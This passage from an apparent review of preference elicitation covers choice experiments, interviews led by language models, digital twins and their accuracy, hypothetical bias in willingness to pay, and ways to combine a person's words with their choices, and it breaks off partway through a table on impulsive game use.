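In practice, researchers change several attributes at once and use a computer to find the weights that make all the answers most probable. The weights also predict choices nobody was asked to make. A €12 class that is 40 minutes away has a utility of −4.4, and a €20 class that is 10 minutes away has a utility of −4.5, so about 52% of people should choose the first.

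The value of an hour does not depend on b, the parameter that made it hard to infer the strength of preferences from choices. If people answered half as consistently, the weights would shrink to 0.1 and 0.025, but an hour would still be worth €15. This estimate is reliable only if people consider price and travel time equally carefully. Someone who reads the prices but skims the travel times will seem not to mind a longer trip.

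A choice experiment also covers only the attributes its designers thought of. If Ruth cares mostly about whether the teacher interrupts her to correct mistakes, her weights on price and travel won't reveal that. A single weight on difficulty would also make harder classes always better or always worse, so researchers who expect people to like a moderate challenge have to include a term that lets utility rise and then fall as difficulty increases.

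Choice experiments overlap with conjoint analysis, a family of methods from market research. Conjoint surveys originally asked people to rate complete product descriptions, according to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026). Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth replaced the ratings with choices, and the company Sawtooth Software developed a version that adjusts later questions to earlier answers. Statisticians also found ways to estimate how much weight one person gives each product feature from only a few answers, by assuming the person is probably somewhat like everyone else.

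### Language models as interviewers

A language model can ask about things that a survey's designers never considered. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes, then gave it the transcript and asked it to predict each person's answers to new questions. The model invented examples for the person to judge in one version, asked yes-or-no questions in another, and asked open-ended questions in a third. The interviews covered which articles people wanted to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

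Li and colleagues divided 388 people among these interviews and several alternatives, including one in which people wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. They scored each method by the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. The interviews beat the written paragraph in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph on all three topics, although the groups were too small for a firm conclusion on the topic of stealing bread. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing.

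Concrete questions may help because people do not have a complete list of their preferences ready. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". General statements can also be ambiguous. Li and colleagues point out that someone who says they like articles about tennis may want to follow the professionals or to improve their own serve.

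Interviews can also collect people's reasons. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that interviews led by a language model brought out considerations and arguments that a detailed standard survey had missed. If Ruth plays the game because it is short, an assistant could offer her a five-minute conversation.

### Choosing the next question

GPT-4 chose its questions in these interviews without calculating how much each one would teach it. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave that job to a separate statistical model. Their system, OPEN, works as follows:

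1. A language model lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. The system creates many possible versions of the person, each with different weights on the features. The weights vary more for the features ranked as important.
3. The system considers every choice between two options that have two features each, which makes 990 possible questions, and picks the one whose answer it expects to narrow down the versions most.
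4. The language model puts this question into ordinary words and adds an example of each option.
5. After the person answers, the system gives more weight to the versions that made this answer likely, and creates new versions close to them.
6. The system uses these versions to predict the person's choices, and returns to step 3 if there is time for another question.

Step 3 measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the system is certain and rises as more possibilities remain. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have an entropy of 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

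EIG(q) = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose an assistant thinks that Ruth wants either to speak or to write, and wants either short or long exercises, with all four combinations equally likely. The entropy is 2 bits. If the assistant asks "speaking or writing?" and she answers accurately, two possibilities remain, so the gain is 1 bit. If it asks whether she wants long speaking exercises, she has a one-in-four chance of saying yes, which settles everything, and a three-in-four chance of saying no, which leaves three possibilities and an entropy of 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 1.19 bits, so the gain is only 0.81 bits, and the assistant should ask about speaking or writing instead.

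Random error in Ruth's answers reduces the information gain. If the gap in utility between speaking and writing is 1, she will name her real preference 73% of the time and the gain falls to 0.16 bits. With a gap of 3, she will name it 95% of the time and the gain is about 0.7 bits. The best question is therefore one that the possible versions of Ruth would answer differently and confidently. A question that every version would answer at random is useless, even though her answer is unpredictable.

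If Ruth says "speaking" and her answers are 95% reliable, the probability of each of the two speaking combinations rises from 25% to 47.5%. The assistant can then ask about length.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people in each condition. After five minutes of questions, the system predicted which article each person would prefer in 15 pairs of New York Times articles. OPEN improved its predictions faster than systems in which a language model chose the questions or made the predictions. But when a language model made the predictions, open-ended questions were far more useful than OPEN's comparisons. The researchers could not combine open-ended questions with OPEN's statistical model because it couldn't use the answers.

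The researchers also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, and these rankings predicted choices poorly. This may be because a ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than the next, not because people misunderstood themselves. OPEN's own predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced its weights to a ranking.

### What later systems have added

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends OPEN to use free text. A language model scores a statement against each feature, and the system treats the scores as evidence of limited strength. It can also add features during the conversation, or include one that peaks at a middle value to represent a preference for moderate difficulty. If Ruth says she will never practise in front of colleagues, GUIDE can make this a hard rule and remove those options. With an ordinary weight, a cheap enough class would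 outweigh her objection.

OPEN asks questions to learn about the person in general, including things that make no difference to the decision. GUIDE prioritizes questions that would settle the ranking of the available options. *VISTA* (2026), a method for adapting a language model to a user's values, prioritizes questions that would help predict the particular answers it needs. For example, if all of tonight's exercises are spoken, asking Ruth whether she likes writing would not help choose between them.

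Other systems don't use a fixed list of features. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) use a language model's predictions of how a person would answer a question to calculate the question's expected information gain. They report large improvements at Twenty Questions and at inferring preferences. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a system for ambiguous requests that simulates an answer to each possible question and checks how much the answer would reduce disagreement among several language models about the right response. Either system could choose poor questions if its models are wrong about how people answer.

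Researchers have also studied the order of the questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to ask general questions before specific ones, such as a question about a favourite genre before one about a particular artist. In the user study in *When and How to Ask* (2026), people likewise preferred early questions to be about attributes rather than particular items, but no single style of question was enough for the whole conversation.

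A system also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. VISTA stops when the best remaining question offers less than a set fraction of what the best first question offered. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) weighs the burden a question puts on the user against the benefit of a more personal answer. At eleven at night, two questions about a ten-minute exercise may bother Ruth more than a slightly worse exercise would.

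The evidence for some of these systems is limited. Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on simulated investors. It made better recommendations than its competitors in the early rounds, but its varied question types made it less stable later. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* also relies on simulated users. They answer from a written profile, whereas a person like Ruth may have no answer until somebody asks.

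### Simulating a person from their answers

Developers can give a language model everything a person has said and ask it to answer as that person would, instead of estimating weights. These simulations are often called digital twins. Park, Zou and colleagues (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024) built them for 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, and also filled in surveys. In the latest version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The researchers withheld these answers from the model and removed questions that overlapped closely with the interview.

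| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age and gender | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls the result normalised accuracy. The twins with both sources score 72.8/79.5, or 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. Measured from that baseline, these twins covered about two thirds of the distance to the person's own consistency, which is a more informative comparison.

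The twins were worse at predicting choices with money at stake. In five economic games, their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for twins that knew only demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. People's own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so there was room for better predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them under different incentives.

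### How much of the accuracy is about the person

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, and reports that digital twins built from it were 87% as consistent with people's answers as people were with their own. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's length. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographics, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

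A twin can score high on this measure without any information about the individual. Suppose Ruth rates a good meal 7 out of 7 and waiting in a queue 1, while her brother rates them 5 and 3. A twin that predicts 6 and 2 for everybody is off by one point each time, so it scores 0.83 for both of them. Its predictions also rise and fall with each person's answers across the two questions. But because its predictions are the same for everybody, they don't show that Ruth enjoys a meal more than her brother does.

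To test for that, researchers check, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers also have twins that gave higher answers. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation across people of only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. The 500 answers therefore added only a little information about individuals.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reached a similar conclusion from four public datasets. They separated the average answer to each question from each person's deviation from it, and found that much of the accuracy reported for simulated people comes from predicting the average. The stable part of the deviations was mostly specific to particular questions rather than a general tendency to answer high or low, and even detailed descriptions left most of it unexplained. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which covers personality questionnaires,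 also warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model can predict individuals. More data about a person may not help, since *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.765 for Twin-2K-500 twins given only demographics and 0.757 for twins given five hundred of the person's own answers.

Different questions may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family. Park and colleagues' interviews covered similar topics, and they contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about much less familiar situations. The models also differed, so the subject matter may not be the whole explanation. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) supports the subject-matter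 explanation, however, since its twins made errors when questions fell far outside what the interview had covered. In that study, twins built from 139 adaptive AI interviews predicted people's responses to marketing no better than twins built from 154 interviews with fixed questions.

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for an hour, then asked them 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. A model that read the whole interview predicted 40.0% of the answers, compared with 40.7% for choosing the most common answer and 39.2% for a model that knew nothing about the person. Adaptive follow-up questions did no better than fixed ones among the 26 people who answered both.

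Su and colleagues then had another language model check the interviews. For 85% of the errors on the multiple-choice dilemmas, it found nothing in the transcripts that favoured the person's choice over the other options. The interviews did help the model guess people's personality types. But we can't tell from Ruth calling herself persistent whether she would stay on the phone to the electricity company for another ten minutes. The researchers recommend asking what people did in similar situations, although the fixed follow-ups, which came closer to doing this, did not improve predictions. The sample was small, and no human checked the audits. Even so, letting an assistant make such decisions for Ruth based on one interview would be risky.

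### Errors that more questions do not remove

Some errors come from ambiguous wording. If Ruth asks for "something challenging," she could mean an exercise she will probably fail or one that takes a lot of effort, and she may not have decided which. An assistant can partly solve this by showing her two exercises and asking which she meant.

Answers that people make up on the spot are harder to deal with. After two weeks, Park and colleagues' participants answered about one question in five differently. Some had probably changed their minds or misread a question, but others may never have had a settled view. If so, a precise weight reported by a system reflects the conversation more than the person's preferences. Li and colleagues found no sign that being interviewed by a language model had changed people's later answers. But the comparison group had just written a paragraph about their preferences,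 so the test could not show whether thinking about the subject had changed both groups' answers.

The wish to look good causes a different problem because it pushes answers in one direction. Suppose Ruth prefers the game to a conversation by 0.5 units of utility, but adds 1 unit to the conversation whenever someone asks, because it sounds more admirable. She will choose the conversation in about 62% of her answers. A system that expects only random error will conclude that she prefers conversations, and its confidence will grow as it asks more questions.

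## How far words and choices disagree, and why

Researchers measure how far people's words depart from their choices by asking about an option and then offering it for real. Economists have mostly done this with prices, because what people say they would pay and what they actually pay are in the same units. More recently, researchers have compared words and choices as ways of telling an AI what someone wants.

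### What people say they would pay

In a typical experiment, one group says what it would pay for something and another group gets the chance to buy it. Researchers divide the average stated amount by the average amount paid. A ratio of 1 means there is no hypothetical bias, and a ratio of 2 means the first group said it would pay twice as much as the second group paid.

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, put the average ratio of stated to real amounts at about 3, based on 29 studies. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, objected that some of that paper's conclusions depended on a few extreme results. They kept 28 studies, with 83 results, that asked what people would pay rather than what they would accept to give something up.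 Each used the same method for the stated and the real amounts. The average ratio was 2.60, but the median was 1.35 and the highest was 25.

A few extreme results can pull the average this far above the median. If nine experiments find a ratio of 1.4 and a tenth finds 14, the average is 2.66 but the median is still 1.4. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, found the same pattern in 462 results from 87 studies, with an average of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average overstatement of only 21%. The common claim that people promise two or three times what they would pay therefore overstates the bias in a typical experiment. If Ruth's neighbours say that the library's Spanish evening is worth €10 to them, they would really pay about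 €7 if the ratio is 1.4, or about €3.30 if it is 3.

Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grows with the amount. By their estimate, people who say they would pay $10 really pay about $10, while people who say $32.50 pay about half of that. If one person's answers followed the same pattern, and she said she would pay $10 for an evening class and $32.50 for a weekend course, the course would really be worth only about 1.6 times as much to her as the class, not more than three times. A constant ratio would do little harm, because if everyone doubled their answers, the council could halve them, and the ranking of options would stay the same.

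The way researchers ask also matters, though it is less clear which way is best. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they had to name an amount. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias when people chose between whole products with several attributes than when they were asked directly about price. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Murphy and colleagues count "Would you pay €10 for this?" as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question.

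*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) reviewed more than 130 studies to see what reduces the bias, and *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) gives the size of the effects. Cheap talk, which means warning people that survey respondents tend to overstate what they would pay and asking them not to, reduced the bias by 41%. Stressing that honest answers matter reduced it by 95%, and asking people how certain they were reduced it by 99%. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) looked closely at twelve articles that tested cheap talk in choice experiments, and only three found that it clearly worked.

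The real payments in these experiments are an imperfect standard too. Some people spend money in a classroom that researchers have set up as a shop, and they may know that someone is watching. Hu told Crane that he also takes these payments "with a grain of salt". About 86% of the results that Atozou and colleagues collected compare different groups of people, so they show that people overstate on average, but not which people do or by how much each.

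### What people intend and what they do

Hypothetical bias concerns offers that may never become real. The intention-behaviour gap is the difference between what people plan to do and what they actually do. Ruth may fully intend to go to a conversation class on Thursday but stay at home because her son is ill.

Health researchers have checked predictions from survey choices against what people later did. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, cite an earlier review that pooled six such studies. The surveys correctly predicted 88% of the people who took up an option, but only 34% of those who turned it down. Suppose 50 out of 100 people will go to a new clinic. At these rates, the survey would predict that 77 will go and be right about 44 of them, or 57%. It would predict that 23 will stay away and be right about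 17 of them, or 74%. These percentages depend on how many people actually go, but an assistant might reasonably give more weight to Ruth's "no, I'd hate that" than to her "yes, I'd love to".

### Instructing an AI in words or by example

Someone who hands decisions to an AI has to describe a whole set of preferences, not just a single price. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people do this better in words or through their choices. They had 267 US adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. Participants then chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would judge the AI against these choices.

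The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a person's first 13 choices, gave another copy the written instructions, and had each predict the new choices. People had a reason to take both tasks seriously because the AI's picks could determine their bonus. The table also includes versions given other information.

| What the AI had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
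|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The AI was right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the person, partly because some of the lotteries were plainly better than their alternatives. The instructions added 6 percentage points to its accuracy, and the choices added 9. Over 13 lotteries, that difference amounts to less than half an extra correct prediction, but it was statistically significant and appeared in both easy and hard questions.

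Two choices between harder pairs did about as well as all the instructions the person had written. Easy pairs were uninformative because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

Claude's instructions show that text can convey almost as much as the choices themselves. They averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239. Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. This is plausible, but Claude was summarising choices it could see, so the result does not show whether people could not express what they wanted or did not know what they wanted. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's own.

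Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this variation must be luck, since a single lottery could decide which method won. But people who made a particular kind of reversal did benefit more from showing their choices. The economist Maurice Allais described reversals of this type in 1953. Suppose Ruth prefers a sure €30 to an 80% chance of €40. Someone then cuts both chances to a quarter of what they were, and she now prefers a 20% chance of €40 to a 25% chance of €30. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, her choices require

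u(€30) > 0.8 × u(€40), and 0.25 × u(€30) < 0.2 × u(€40).

Multiplying the second condition by four gives u(€30) < 0.8 × u(€40), which contradicts the first. No utility function fits both choices, though many people make both.

Ellis and Huang gave each person four chances to make such a reversal. For people who made none, instructions and choices worked about equally well. With each reversal, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that the preferences of people who make reversals have more parts to describe, such as how they feel about certainty. Careless people would also make reversals by accident and be harder to predict by any method, but that does not obviously explain why the instructions lost more accuracy.

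People were bad at judging which method would work better for them. Before making the new choices, each person decided whether to give the AI their instructions or their earlier choices. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that worked better, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people picked the method they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two. If an assistant asked Ruth whether to go by her words or her habits, her answer might be little better than a guess.

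The researchers also gave the AI both a person's written instructions and their choices. When these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. So which AI model is used can affect whether a person's words or choices prevail, even if nobody has decided which should.

### What people say they value in an AI's answers

Lotteries are simple enough that a person could, in principle, describe their preferences between them completely. It is harder to say what makes an AI's answer good. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, participants first rated how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them. They then held about six conversations each, in which up to four AI models answered the same opening message, and scored every answer out of 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen,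 Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the stated priorities with the scores, using data from 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

They first represented each quality by something a computer could measure in the text. They counted numbers and capitalised words for factuality, and phrases expressing caution for safety. On average, people who said a quality mattered more to them did not detectably reward the matching features more. The strongest influence was length, which the survey had not asked about. An answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher, with the other features held equal.

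This mismatch does not show that people do not know what they value, because their priorities did match their scores when Chen and colleagues replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each AI model seemed. When people placed a quality one standard deviation higher among their priorities, the reward they gave for it rose by 0.93 points, compared with 0.08 points for the text features. The relationship disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality. Even with the right pairing it was weak, since a person's scores for answers to the same message typically ranged over 52 points.

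Participants also commented on their conversations in their own words. Those who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less in their other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers rewarded it more. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' survey rankings of the seven qualities added no detectable information about how much they rewarded length. The comments are incomplete evidence because the researchers' program missed about four in five requests for shorter or longer answers.

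An assistant may therefore learn things from a concrete request that a list of priorities leaves out. Ruth's request for "something challenging" is about as abstract as saying that factuality matters. If she said she wanted to get about one sentence in three wrong, the assistant would have a specific difficulty to aim for. This is only an analogy, because PRISM had no questions about difficulty, but it would be easy to test.

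Knowing about the individual hardly improved predictions. A model that made the same predictions for everyone was right 65.8% of the time about which of two answers a person would score higher. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction per 770 pairs. A better general model, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points, or about one more per 90 pairs.

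People differed from one another in lasting ways, especially over length, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's tastes. When Chen and colleagues estimated these tastes separately from two halves of each person's conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated. They then simulated people with stable differences of the size they had estimated, and the estimates from the two halves were only slightly more closely related. The tiny gain from personal information therefore does not show that people want the same things.

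Chen and colleagues describe two similar projects. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of the PRISM participants two years later and found that training an AI on one person's preferences was only marginally better than training it on everyone's. For LiteraryTaste, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked 60 readers about their tastes and had each reader choose the text they preferred in 100 pairs of creative texts. What readers said about their tastes was of limited use in modelling their choices. A shortage of choices is a less convincing explanation here than in PRISM, because each reader made 100.

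The models in PRISM were also very different from current ones. Their answers had a length limit, and half were no longer than 57 words, so a longer answer may often have been more complete. People who now receive several pages in reply to a short question may not reward length in the same way.

### Why words and choices disagree

Some evidence suggests that words and choices disagree because people have poor self-knowledge. When PRISM participants explained their choices, their reasons closely matched how helpful or factual the answer had seemed to them, but barely reflected measurable features such as length. Longer answers also tended to seem more factual, so someone could correctly report choosing an answer because it seemed informative without noticing that its length helped make it seem so. Participants gave their reasons and impressions together, after choosing, so some of the match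 may come from hindsight. However, people whose comments asked for shorter answers did reward length less, which suggests they had some insight into their preferences. People's failure to pick the better method in Ellis and Huang's experiment is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems, because the task required them to predict how an AI would use information about them, which is different from knowing what they like.

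Sometimes the gap comes from how qualities are measured. In PRISM, the priorities went from useless to somewhat informative when the researchers changed how they measured the qualities, even though the people, their priorities and their scores stayed the same. Part of the improvement may have come from averaging many people's opinions, which gives a steadier measure than counting words in one answer. Chen and colleagues accept this, but most of their text features still had little to do with the qualities that participants perceived. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with Ruth if it measured an exercise's difficulty by how rare its words were. It might conclude that she ignores her own requests for a challenge, when the challenge she has in mind is speaking to a stranger.

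People may also want different things in different situations. PRISM participants rewarded length more in conversations about controversial topics and when their own messages were long. For most of the features, people's tastes varied at least as much from one conversation to the next as from one person to another. Similarly, in research on prices, *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) reports that models of hypothetical bias improved substantially once they included how familiar the task was and what cues the setting provided. Ruth asks for a challenge on Sunday morning and plays the game on Tuesday night, and she could be right about what she wants both times. If so, an assistant that averaged the two and always gave her moderately hard exercises would serve her badly on both days.

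Finally, random error can make words and choices disagree even when both come from the same preference. Suppose Ruth prefers conversation to the game, says so 90% of the time, and chooses it 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. Her words and choices will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Such errors best explain the unstable estimates of individual tastes in PRISM. They do not explain hypothetical bias well, because random errors should make people understate about as often as they overstate.

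Hypothetical bias pushes answers upwards, possibly because people who are unsure tend to say yes when it costs them nothing. This would fit the finding that asking people how certain they are removes almost all of the gap. However, researchers who ask about certainty can treat an unsure yes as a no, which would lower the average even if people had exaggerated to look generous. Budgets may also contribute. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias for expensive products, as they had predicted, because people can name a price they could not afford.

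People's words and choices can disagree even when they are sincere. The participants in Ellis and Huang's experiment had money to gain from honest instructions and nothing embarrassing to hide, yet their instructions predicted their choices less well than their earlier choices did. Some people surely are insincere, and a resident who badly wants the council to run a Spanish evening has a reason to exaggerate what she would pay for it. A gap between words and choices doesn't show that someone is irrational, either. A person who says she would pay €10 for the evening may refuse to pay more than €7 at the door because she sees that there are thirty people in the room.

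An assistant could test some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If Ruth asks for a challenge on Sunday but plays the game on Tuesday, it could ask her again on Tuesday. If she asks for the game, the situation probably explains the difference. If she still asks for a challenge, she may want a different kind of challenge from those it has offered. If her answer changes from one Tuesday to the next for no apparent reason, the assistant should not read much into any single answer.

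## Combining words and choices when they conflict

An assistant often has to act before it knows why a person's words and choices disagree. Ruth has asked for a challenge, but her thumb is over the vocabulary game, and a suggestion is only useful in the next few seconds. Statisticians have good methods for combining both kinds of evidence in one model, but when the two conflict, someone still has to decide which to correct.

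### One utility, two sources

Transport economists needed such methods to forecast demand for services that did not exist yet. Records of real journeys show what travellers do, but longer journeys usually cost more, so it is hard to tell how much people mind the time and how much they mind the price. In a survey, researchers can vary time and price separately and ask about hypothetical train services, though people may not travel as they say they would.

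Joint estimation fits one model to both sources. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, write the utility of an option as

real journeys: utility = βx + αw + error

survey answers: utility = βx + γz + error

x stands for attributes such as price and travel time. The weights β are the same in both lines, which means people trade time against money the same way when they answer and when they travel. The term γz covers whatever affects only the answers, including any bias, and αw covers whatever affects only the journeys. The errors can also differ in size, so a scale parameter μ multiplies the utilities behind the survey answers. It is below 1 if the answers are noisier than the journeys. A computer then looks for the values that make all the journeys and answers together most probable.

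They applied this to a Japanese rail route on which only four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages. Those four trains cost no more than the others and were always full, so the researchers could not tell from ticket sales how many people would switch to rail if more trains had such carriages. They therefore asked bus and car passengers to rank rail, bus and car under scenarios such as thirteen high-grade trains a day.

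The estimated value of an hour of travel time to business travellers was about 1,500 yen from their real journeys, 400 yen from their survey answers, and 560 yen from the joint model. These figures are very uncertain, because none of the three estimated weights on travel time was clearly different from zero. For the forecast, Morikawa and colleagues kept the shared weights and the survey's estimate of the appeal of high-grade trains, but took each mode's general popularity from the real journeys. They predicted that thirteen such trains would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%, while cutting travel time by a tenth would add only 0.2 percentage points. Their forecast for the existing service matched the real passenger counts almost exactly, but their method of setting each mode's popularity guarantees this, so the match is little evidence that the other forecasts were right.

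*Combining RP and SP data* criticises a popular shortcut for joint estimation because the shortcut treats all answers as independent, even though each person usually answers several questions. If Ruth answers ten questions in one cheerful sitting, her mood affects all ten, and a model that counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will make its estimates seem more precise than they are.

### When noise cannot explain the conflict

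Imagine that Ruth's brother gets a message every morning asking whether he wants to exercise that day. He says yes on nine days out of ten and goes on four days out of ten, and this continues for a year. In the logit model, the logarithm of the odds equals the reliability b times the utility gap u between exercising and staying at home. For his answers it is ln(9/1) = 2.20, and for his actions it is ln(4/6) = −0.41:

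b(answers) × u = 2.20

b(actions) × u = −0.41

Neither b can be negative unless he reliably picks what he likes less, so u has to be positive to fit his answers and negative to fit his actions. Extra noise can pull a proportion towards 50% but not past it. If an analyst fitted a single utility to equal numbers of answers and days anyway, the model would predict 65% for both, which is badly wrong for each.

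Something has to be added to the model. If his answers and actions are equally reliable, u could be −0.41, with 2.60 added to exercise whenever someone asks him, perhaps because it sounds healthy. Or u could be 2.20, with tiredness subtracting 2.60 by six in the evening. Or he could have two sets of wants, one at breakfast and one after work, neither a distortion of the other. All three explanations fit the nine and the four perfectly, and another year of the same messages would not show which is right.

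The reliabilities are easier to estimate if something affects both his answers and his actions. Suppose rain lowers the log-odds of his going by 1 but the log-odds of his saying yes by only 0.5. If he dislikes rain equally in both cases, his answers respond half as strongly to what he wants, so μ is 0.5. The gap between the two sources, measured in the utility behind his actions, is then 2.20/0.5 + 0.41, or about 4.8. But we still can't tell from the rain whether the mistake is in what he says or in what he does.

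Morikawa and colleagues could avoid this question because they wanted to predict how many people would take the train. A gym deciding how many treadmills to buy can avoid it too, and should plan for four days in ten. But a friend deciding whether to drag him out for a run needs to know whether he would be glad of it.

### Words, corrections and actions as choices from a set

Joint estimation handles survey answers and purchases, but people also show what they want by interrupting, correcting and complaining. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these behaviours as choices from a set of options, even if the person never saw them listed. To interpret a behaviour this way, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each option corresponds to.

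| What the person does | What they could have done | Corresponding robot behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two paths | Picked the other | The chosen path |
| Says "Do not go over the water" | Said something else | Any path that fits the sentence, all equally likely |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it differently | The old path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Left it on | The path so far, then standing still |

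The probability of each option then follows the Boltzmann formula, using the average reward of the behaviour it corresponds to. Since every kind of evidence now has a probability under each possible reward function, the robot can combine them by ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose Ruth types "help me write to my landlord in Spanish", and from her words the assistant thinks it 60% likely that she wants a finished letter and 40% likely that she wants to write one herself. It starts on a full draft, and after two sentences she presses stop. If she wants a finished letter, the full draft is worth 2 units more to her than the two sentences. If she wants to write it herself, it is worth 2 units less. With β = 1, she would press stop 12% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. The probability that she wants to write it herself rises to

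(0.4 × 0.88) / (0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.12) = 83%.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may get the set of options wrong. If her son had just shouted from the bath, we learn very little about the letter from her pressing stop.

The framework could also explain the behavior of Ruth's brother without a bias or a second set of wants. At breakfast, he may picture "exercise" as a run in the park in daylight, but at six his option is a run in the dark after a day at work. He could want the first run and not the second under the same reward function. We could test this by asking him at breakfast about that evening's run specifically. If he still says yes and regularly stays at home, one reward function will not be enough, because he may really be in conflict with himself.

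### When more use means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model someone in that position. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps without noticing. A kind host might refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Applied to Ruth's vocabulary game, it works like this:

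1. Her reflective side decides whether to open the game, knowing that she may get drawn in.
2. After each round there is a probability q that she still has a use for another. Until that runs out, each round is worth v to her on average.
3. Each round also has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive side, in which case she starts the next one without thinking.
4. When her reflective side has had enough, she can stop only after a round that does not appeal to her impulsive side.
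5. Every round costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead, such as sleeping.

She wants 1/(1 − q) rounds on average, and her impulsive side adds another p/(1 − p), which are worth nothing to her. So

rounds played = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With W set to 1, four versions of the game give these results:

| Version of the game | p | q | v | Rounds played | Net benefit |
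|---|---|---|---|---|---|
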